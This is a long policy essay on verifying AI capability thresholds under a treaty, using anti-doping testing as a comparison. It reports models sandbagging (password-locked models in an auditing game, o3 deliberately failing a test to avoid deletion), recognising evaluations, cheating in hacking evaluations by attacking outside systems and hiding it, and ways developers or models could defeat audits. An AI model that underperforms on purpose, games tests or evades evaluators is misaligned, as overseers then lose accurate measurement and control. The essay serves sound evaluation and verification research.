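| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
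| Breadth of capability gain | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

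Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may then raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 regardless of the other three criteria. If Anthropic's retest was right, Amazon's technique would probably be level 0, however easy it was to use. If the retest missed a real advantage, the other criteria would count and the level could be considerably higher. The scale would therefore have given both sides common terms in June, but the rating would still have depended on a test that only one of them had published.

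The standard of comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have received a high score. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for a flaw that defenders know about, but it is more troubling for a general ability. Several developers could release equally dangerous models and lower the scores of one another's jailbreaks, even though attackers would have more models to use.

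WADA also changes its List, but it publishes each version before that version takes effect. Under the draft scale, a competitor's release could change a jailbreak's score without advance notice. The draft does not specify who decides the score when a developer and a government disagree.

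## A urine sample is fixed, but a capability result depends on testing effort

In the Fable 5 dispute, nobody accused Amazon's researchers of inventing their results. A dispute under a treaty could be about the results themselves. Two laboratories could test identical copies of a model's weights and report opposite findings without either having made a mistake.

Two tests of the same model could disagree because a score depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists four other influences: the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind, and how they sample the model's answers. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method affected results on certain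 multi-step tasks much more than the model version did.

### What a failed attempt proves

Breaking into a test network by permitted means shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe only performance, so their result is a lower bound on what the model can do. As *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out, an outsider with better tools, more computing power or different ideas about the model's strengths may get more out of it than its developer did.

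The simplest example is the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 2% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. If one laboratory makes 10 attempts and another makes 100, there is a 71% chance that only the second sees a success. Even if both make 10 attempts, their results will differ about 30% of the time by chance alone.

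Which figure matters more, the 2% or the 87%, depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when the protected file has opened, so he can keep trying until it does. Someone with a hundred sets of instructions for making a toxin, two of them correct, cannot easily tell which two to follow. The 87% is also correct only if every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that always solves one task in fifty and never solves the other forty-nine also averages 2%, but repeating the tasks would not raise its score.

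A failed test is more informative when the testers make more attempts, up to a point. A hundred failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. But a model with a success rate of 0.3% would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, which a government could easily afford. The 3% limit also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used, and better ones might raise the success rate above it.

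To judge how strongly a failure to bring out an ability suggests that a model lacks it, testers need a reference model known to have the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a positive control. Suppose a procedure brings out the ability in 90% of trials on the reference model and never reports it in a model that lacks it. A failure is then ten times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it. A second failure raises the ratio to a hundred if it is independent, meaning that the testers start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

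Anti-doping laboratories can buy or make the banned substance for their control samples, but a tester examining the most capable model may have no other model known to have the ability in question to use as a control. Two laboratories that use the same weak prompts will also miss the same abilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

A developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold therefore has to defend its testing as well as its scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a company could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The company would have to explain why its tests were sufficient evidence and list the ways its argument could fail. This standard is demanding because, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*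 (2025), tests at that time were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

### An experiment with hidden abilities

Sandbagging makes failures even harder to interpret, because testers who work hard may still see only what the model or its developer lets them see. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested how well investigators can detect sandbagging. The researchers, most from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formed two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

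The red team needed sandbaggers whose true ability it could verify, so it locked two models with passwords. Each model used its full ability only when its password appeared in its instructions, and otherwise imitated a much smaller model. Cedar was locked on most tasks, and Oak only on hacking tasks. Oak's password was easy to overlook, because it was just the indentation of its tool description, which had to be two spaces instead of the usual four.

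The other three models were honest, but the red team had given them features that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked more powerful than it was.

In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts and tried a range of prompts, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

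The prompts misled the team most. Honest models also improved when the instructions changed, even when the new text, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the task. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second round the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then retested the suspect. They caught Cedar because its scores rose sharply, but they still classified only two models correctly.

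| Model | What it really was | First verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | Honest (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | Sandbagging (right) | Honest (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, with language switching | Sandbagging (wrong) | Honest (right) |
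| Yew | Honest, and weaker than it looked | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

The second verdicts were closer than the table suggests. The team put the probability of sandbagging at 49% for both Oak and Maple, just under the 50% limit for treating a model as honest, so it judged both honest and was right about only one. The team had also run out of time to train Oak on a hacking task. When the researchers did so after the game, a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

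One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. A regulator applying a capability threshold could train a model briefly before measuring it, without having to prove that it had been sandbagging. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that outside testers do not always get the access they need to train a model. The method may also be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.

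The false alarms raise another problem, because training meant to reveal a hidden ability may also teach a new one. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions after training on one demonstration, although it had been hiding nothing. The small model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. Even Oak gained far more from the demonstration than the 13 points its password unlocked, which suggests that the training taught it something as well as removing the lock. If a model crossed a threshold only after this training, its developer could reasonably reply that the testers had created the ability they reported.

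The experiment involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Password locks may also be easier to undo than underperformance that a model adopts as its own strategy. But a developer that wanted to deceive inspectors could train its model much as the red team did, so the experiment is close to the case that would worry a treaty partner.

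Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains part of the blue team's trouble mathematically. A model that can draw every distinction its examiner draws, and others too, can answer as though it drew fewer. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, and an examiner who tries both will notice. Testing can therefore show that a model fails to draw a distinction, but not that it is hiding an ability to draw more. If a strong model imitated a weaker one exactly, an examiner who saw only its behaviour could not tell them apart, however many questions they asked.

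Cedar's imitation was not exact, and training and probes go beyond watching behaviour, so the proof does not show that sandbagging is undetectable in general. It does mean that a developer who relies only on behavioural tests to argue that its model lacks an ability must assume that the model was not sandbagging. Rival governments would dispute that assumption first. Mahran also treats a model whose weights have changed through training as a different agent, and a developer would make roughly the same argument against a finding that depended on training.

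### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can react to a test while it is under way. Athletes sometimes know that a test is coming and plan their doping around it, but their urine cannot react to the laboratory's analysis once they have sealed the bottles.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a hidden note saying that they would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The result shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but because the researchers had planted a strong incentive, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

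Models often recognise ordinary tests. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model to say it is being tested will therefore miss most cases. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in 2026, mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so.

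A model may recognise a test and still do its best, but recognition gives two laboratories another way to disagree. A model inclined to hide its abilities would perform differently if one laboratory built a simulated company that it took for real and the other built one that looked artificial. The same inclination would make the positive control misleading, because the procedure would be better at bringing out the abilities of a reference model that always tries hard than those of the disputed model.

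### Successes obtained by cheating

So far, testing errors have consistently made scores too low. But a success proves an ability only if the model did the task, and models often try to pass without doing it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined hacking tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. The rules allow it to attack certain systems and forbid everything else. AISI used an automated monitor to check the records for forbidden actions and found that every model it examined had attempted some. Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems.

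Asking the models about their attempts to cheat did not help much. They did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures, as far as it knows. It also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, though it expects they may get better at hiding it.

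Cheating mostly created extra work for AISI, but it made one of METR's results almost unusable. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It calls this the model's time horizon. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. According to The Decoder, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

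If a treaty had set a threshold at 100 hours, two examiners could have reviewed the same recordings of the model's attempts and placed it on opposite sides of the threshold. More testing would not have resolved their disagreement, because they would have disagreed about which successes to count.

Throwing out forbidden successes isn't always right either. A model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some hacking ability, even though it hasn't solved the task. A developer would want to exclude the attempt, while a regulator worried about hacking might consider it the most alarming result. The rules would have to specify beforehand how examiners should score such an attempt.

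### Longer tasks and vaguer answers

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Many of the old tasks had become too easy for models, so METR added some that it estimated would take humans far longer. It also added open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check.

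According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one of these tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then judged. They considered none of the designs useful, but rated the work of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, the models had been clearly below it. Other researchers might well have set the bar elsewhere. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

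Time horizons were imprecise even for tasks that a program can score. In January, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. An estimate of 30 hours would be compatible with anything from 15 to 60. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models came close to solving all the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

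An independent reanalysis suggests that such measurements support claims about the overall trend better than claims about an individual model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including tasks that the human testers had failed. The estimated doubling rate of time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an individual model's time horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

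A government could therefore be fairly sure that models were improving quickly but unable to tell whether a particular model had crossed a given threshold. If time horizons double about every four months, as they have recently, a twofold error equals about four months of progress. That may be acceptable in a forecast, but a dispute concerns one model on one date, so any allowance for error, like the guard band in anti-doping, would have to be very wide.

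### The stored samples from Beijing and London

A good objection to this argument is that a developer can freeze a model's weights as securely as an athlete seals a bottle, and that doping results also depend on the testing method. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) showed the second point when it retested its stored samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games.

The IOC carried out 4,800 tests around the Beijing Games and later selected 1,053 of the samples for reanalysis (IOC, 2017). The laboratories used improved methods to look for substances that they could not have identified at the time of the Games (IOC, March 2017 update). By 30 November 2017, retests had produced 65 new cases from Beijing (five from a first round in 2009 and 60 from 2016) and another 49 from London (IOC, 2017).

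About 6% of the reanalysed Beijing samples led to a case, but that figure is a poor guide to the samples that weren't retested. According to the IOC's *Beijing 2008 and London 2012 reanalysis programme*, the retests followed months of intelligence-gathering, so the IOC was looking where it expected to find doping.

A negative result in 2008 was also a lower bound, because it showed that the laboratory had found nothing with the methods of the day. Dozens of athletes kept their competition results for years because those methods were not good enough to catch them. The contrast between a fixed sample and a variable capability is too simple if it means that chemistry gives the same answer whatever the effort.

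A narrower difference remains. The substances in an athlete's sample, and their amounts, are fixed before anyone analyses it. A better instrument measures those amounts more accurately and doesn't add to them, unless someone contaminates the sample. More effort on a model can reveal an ability, add to it or, as with Oak, do both at once. No natural point separates elicitation from teaching, and with enough training even a weak model would acquire new abilities.

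Anti-doping rules and capability thresholds also cover different periods. A doping panel wants to know what was in an athlete's body on one day in August 2008, and later chemistry can only make the answer more accurate. A capability threshold is meant to protect people from what users will be able to do with a model, including users with better tools than the testers had. The same frozen weights could correctly be found below the threshold in one year and above it two years later, if someone had written better software for directing the model in the meantime.

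A late finding is also less useful for AI. The IOC can take back a medal eight years later, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies if a better test shows that the model was dangerous.

Results vary between laboratories on the same day partly for institutional reasons, so the full-transfer view has a point here. Accredited anti-doping laboratories seldom argue about how thoroughly to test a sample, because WADA sets their methods and decision limits. AI regulators could likewise rule, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it completes a given set of tasks more than half the time, with listed tools, a fixed computing budget and no more than a hundred attempts at each. Two laboratories that followed this rule would be measuring the same thing.

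Such a rule would have to specify whether examiners should train the model further before testing it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* distinguishes between models that run on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for attempts to elicit dangerous abilities, and models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker with the weights can train the model further, so examiners should probably do so too. If a model stays on guarded servers, a dangerous ability that appears only after further training would be a threat only if someone stole the weights or the developer offered training as a service.

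The level of testing effort set by the rule would always be somewhat arbitrary. Too little effort would clear models that a determined government could turn into weapons, while too much would flag models that were dangerous only in the hands of experts who hardly needed them. Each side in a dispute would know which level suited it, as the arms-control view predicts. But they could argue over the level before the treaty came into force, when neither knew whose model would be tested first.

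For now, the evidence best fits the selective view. A common protocol could settle a case in which a model clearly succeeds by permitted means, because further testing would not undo the success. It could also establish that a model failed under stated conditions, but that failure would not prove that the model lacks the ability. The parties would still have to decide how much reassurance to take from it.

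### Testing whether laboratories agree

An experiment could show whether that judgement is too cautious or too generous. The organisers would send the weights of the same set of models to several laboratories, as in an anti-doping proficiency test. Some models would have abilities locked behind a password and others would be weak, with no hidden abilities, but the laboratories would not know which were which.

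In one round, every laboratory would follow the same protocol. In another, each would use its own best methods within a fixed budget of time and computing power. The organisers would count how often the laboratories put a model on the same side of the threshold, and how often they were right. Both counts are needed because the laboratories could agree with one another and all miss Cedar. The organisers would also have every laboratory score the same transcripts, to find out whether disagreements came from running the tests or from deciding what counted as cheating.

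If laboratories agreed and were right in both rounds, supporters of full transfer would have good reason to trust accredited examiners. If they agreed only under the common protocol, a treaty would have to specify the testing effort in detail, and the laboratories' findings would hold only for that effort. If they still disagreed under the common protocol about models well away from the threshold, governments would have little reason to accept any laboratory's finding as binding.

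The trial would need to include some models close to the threshold, where real disputes are most likely, and some open-ended tasks. Taylor and colleagues used only tasks with clear right answers, which are the easiest to score. Even a successful trial would not show whether testers could find an ability that nobody had thought to look for, because the organisers could plant only abilities they already knew how to bring out. That kind of ability is what a government would fear most about a rival's model.

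## Athletes hand over the sample, but developers keep the model and the records

Examiners could follow an agreed protocol perfectly and still test the wrong model. After handing over the sealed bottles, an athlete cannot swap the urine sample, limit the analysts' time with it or edit their report. These safeguards can fail, as they did when the Russian state corrupted the Moscow laboratory, but an athlete acting alone has little chance of defeating them.

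A developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets examiners send it questions over the internet. The developer also keeps the training records and logs, controls the safeguards, decides when access begins and ends, and may have a say in what the examiners publish.

In sport, the code on a sample bottle keeps analysts from knowing whose sample they have. METR's code names protect developers from leaks, but the researchers testing a model still know whose it is. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff discuss unreleased models only by code name, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

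### Where a developer could change the finding

A developer can sometimes avoid the test altogether. On 9 September, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, the British institute. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

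The British government has since given a more reassuring account. In a written answer of 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that AISI still tests the world's most capable models before deployment. Both accounts could be true if AISI tested some leading models and missed others. But the companies appear to have had a choice about testing, whereas an athlete who refuses a test commits a violation.

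A developer that agrees to a test still controls several things that could change the result.

| What the developer controls | How it could change the finding | What happens in sport |
|---|---|---|
| The version of the model | Examiners test a weaker version than customers or employees use | The athlete seals the bottles in front of an officer |
| Limits on the model | A hidden filter makes a capable model look weak | The athlete cannot shield part of the sample from analysis |
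| Time and computing power | Access ends before examiners bring out the ability | The laboratory decides how to schedule its analysis |
| The choice of records | Examiners see only the logs and scores that favour the developer | The laboratory produces its own records |
| Redaction | Readers cannot check how the examiners reached their conclusion | The athlete cannot edit the laboratory's report |

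An examiner can receive the wrong version of a model even if no one intends to deceive. A company may send some requests to a cheaper model to save money, and the replies will still look competent. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

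In June 2026, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor complained that undisclosed limits on Fable 5 made outside results uninterpretable. If a limited model fails a test, an outsider cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the limit caused the failure. The outsider also cannot exclude the affected answers unless they are marked. A developer has some reason to hide such limits, because attackers could get around a limit more easily if they could see when it was operating. But the developer could tell examiners about the limits in confidence, or give them a version of the model without any.

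An outside assessment of a model can depend heavily on the developer's own records. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, then approved the final text. METR took no payment and disclosed these terms, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

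### What METR could see and what it could publish

Two months later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". The study is therefore an example of a case where the developer kept the model and the records, but conditions were unusually favourable to the examiner.

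From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic provided METR with benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

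Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. They also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether a finding depended significantly on what was removed. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

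The remaining evidence is much weaker. METR's main published analysis uses an index that combines many benchmarks and estimates the acceleration at 1.9 times. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. A reader who accepts the doubling is therefore relying partly on METR's judgment. That judgment is some evidence, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second examiner could have interpreted it differently in good faith.

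The missing evidence matters for a capability threshold that Anthropic set for itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

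METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. METR could raise this small capability dispute with confidence because Anthropic had shown it the private report, which contained a weaker denial than the public version.

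### Checking a developer's own argument

An anti-doping laboratory tests the sample itself, whereas METR's reviews of risk reports are closer to checking the developer's own analysis. In May 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

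METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that the developer had not presented. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

Much of the relevant material was private here too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an internal review, results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. METR prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which lets readers see what Anthropic first submitted.

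In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to sabotage the people using them in ways that could lead to catastrophe. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raises three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft. The exchange probably improved Anthropic's report, but it also means the public saw a case that METR had already helped to fix.

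For that review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions its assessment would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Such a checklist is useful only if the developer answers honestly, and METR warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

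METR also needs companies to keep inviting it back. It acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that relying on good working relationships influenced how it designed the project, including its decision to offer participating companies a "silent exit". If a company had taken the offer, readers would presumably never have known. METR also removed some supporting details without marking each removal, after judging which ones mattered to its conclusions. It showed companies the near-final draft a week before publication, but only to give them notice, not to ask for their approval.

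### The case for secrecy

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than an athlete would. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, and an account of how a company trained it could help a rival build another, whereas an athlete's urine sample is useless to competitors. When the feared capability is faster AI research, publishing the details could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to catch. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions on roughly these grounds but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check.

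Outsiders have sometimes agreed that redactions were justified. In its 2025 review, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and considered the redactions justified on balance. It thought publishing the removed details would plausibly help competitors and do little or nothing for safety. In November 2026, Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

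These reasons count much more against publishing the evidence than against showing it to someone who must keep it secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, has been testing that difference. On 27 November, he asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

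The same day, Byrne (2026) replied that these were reasons not to publish the report, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. His argument is largely sound, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The episode is not encouraging for a treaty. Anthropic gave a trusted American non-profit extensive access but refused the first request from a parliamentary committee in an allied country. It would be even less likely to open its files to inspectors from China, and the American government might well forbid it.

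The arms-control view therefore seems right about research records, at least for now. The model may be easier to examine, because cryptographers and chip-makers have developed ways to check a computation without revealing everything that went into it.

### Tying a result to exact weights

The simplest of these tools is a fingerprint of the weights. A cryptographic hash function converts a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string or to recover the weights from the string.

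A developer could publish a model's fingerprint when training ends. If a dispute arose, the examiners would compute the fingerprint of the copy they received and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the developer had not substituted another file, much as the code and seal on a bottle show that the laboratory has the right sample. The same check would work for a reference copy, a sealed and unalterable copy of the disputed weights and software that an agreement could require developers to deposit.

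A test result depends on the model's standing instructions, filters and settings for generating answers as well as its weights, so the developer would have to fingerprint all of them. The rules would also have to cover harmless changes. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which gives it a new fingerprint even if its abilities hardly change.

A fingerprint also cannot show that the file in the vault produced the answers an examiner received over the internet. Anthropic and academic partners addressed this problem in November 2026 with a prototype called FlashProve. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a provider first commits to a model and can then prove, without revealing anything else about the weights, that each response came from it. If examiners and ordinary customers check their responses against the same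 commitment, the developer cannot secretly give them different models.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has released. The provider takes about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip can then prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

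Pogorelec reports that generating text with proofs takes at least 70 times as much work per chip as without them. No company would accept that much extra work for all its customers, but it might be tolerable in a dispute. A hundred attempts at a hacking task, each 100,000 tokens long, come to ten million tokens, which would take one chip about 25 hours at the reported speed. Long attempts would probably take more time per token, and the largest models would be slower still.

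An examiner could also save work by collecting all the answers first and then demanding proofs for a random selection. If the developer had used a weaker model for 5% of the answers, a random check of 60 answers would expose the substitution about 95% of the time.

Anthropic built this system, so a rival would want to inspect it before relying on it. The company has published the code, including a checking program whose key properties the team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But it does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working software match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

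### Testing weights without seeing them

FlashProve assumes that the developer runs the model. Confidential computing lets examiners test the model on a machine that neither side fully controls. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot access. The processor measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built in.

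The parties would first agree on a testing program and record its fingerprint. The developer would send its weights encrypted and release the key only after the signed measurement showed that the agreed program was running. The examiners would send their test questions the same way. The program would run the test and release only the result, so the examiners would never see the weights and the developer would never see the questions.

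OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with private data, has piloted this kind of arrangement with AISI and Anthropic. The pilot is encouraging because it brought together a government tester and a leading developer, each of which has secrets to protect. But all three organisations wanted it to work, whereas a party to a treaty dispute might prefer the test to fail.

That party might also distrust the hardware. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) observes that methods of this kind depend on the chip-maker. China's government would have to believe that an American company had put no back door in its processors, and the American government would be just as wary of Chinese ones. The parties could run the same test on chips from both countries and compare the results, but each would then have to trust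 the other's chip with the weights.

Confidential computing also makes elicitation harder. Good testers read the model's answers, change their approach and sometimes train the model further, as the investigators in the sandbagging game did. An enclave can support all of this, but each transcript that leaves it may reveal something the developer wants to protect. Releasing only a final score reveals the least, but it also leaves the examiner least likely to notice that something went wrong.

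### Hiding the questions that count

Godinot and colleagues approach the problem without special chips. They start from the fact that a company can behave well for an auditor and differently for everyone else, and they use Meta as an example. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found, which made scam ads seem less common than they were.

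Their mathematics concerns fairness. Suppose an auditor asks a lender's model to approve or reject 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates exceeds the legal limit by one percentage point. The lender can hide the excess by changing only two answers, because the number required is the excess gap times the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200.

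The auditor can include check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the lender changes *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor has *k* check questions that the lender cannot recognise, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. With 20 check questions among the 400, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a lender that changes two answers. If the lender had to change 20 answers, the chance would be 64%.

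In the new protocol, the auditor hides the real questions in a much larger set, and the lender must answer all of them and commit to the answers. The auditor then reads only the answers to the real questions, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Because the lender doesn't know which answers those are, Godinot and colleagues prove, it must falsify substantially more answers to hide the same unfairness, which makes it easier to catch.

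The proof assumes that a regulator can impose the procedure, which states would have to negotiate. It also covers only models that give yes-or-no answers, although Godinot and colleagues argue the approach extends to other measures. Capability tests would be more difficult. A lender has to keep its answers plausible while balancing two groups, but a developer could make its model worse at every task in the set, and the result would look like an ordinary weak model. The extra questions would also cost far more if each were a hacking task that took hours.

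Check questions would still help if the developer had already released the model. Examiners could give it the same tasks through an ordinary customer account and compare the results. This would not work if the developer had also weakened the model for customers or had not released it.

### Models that nobody declared

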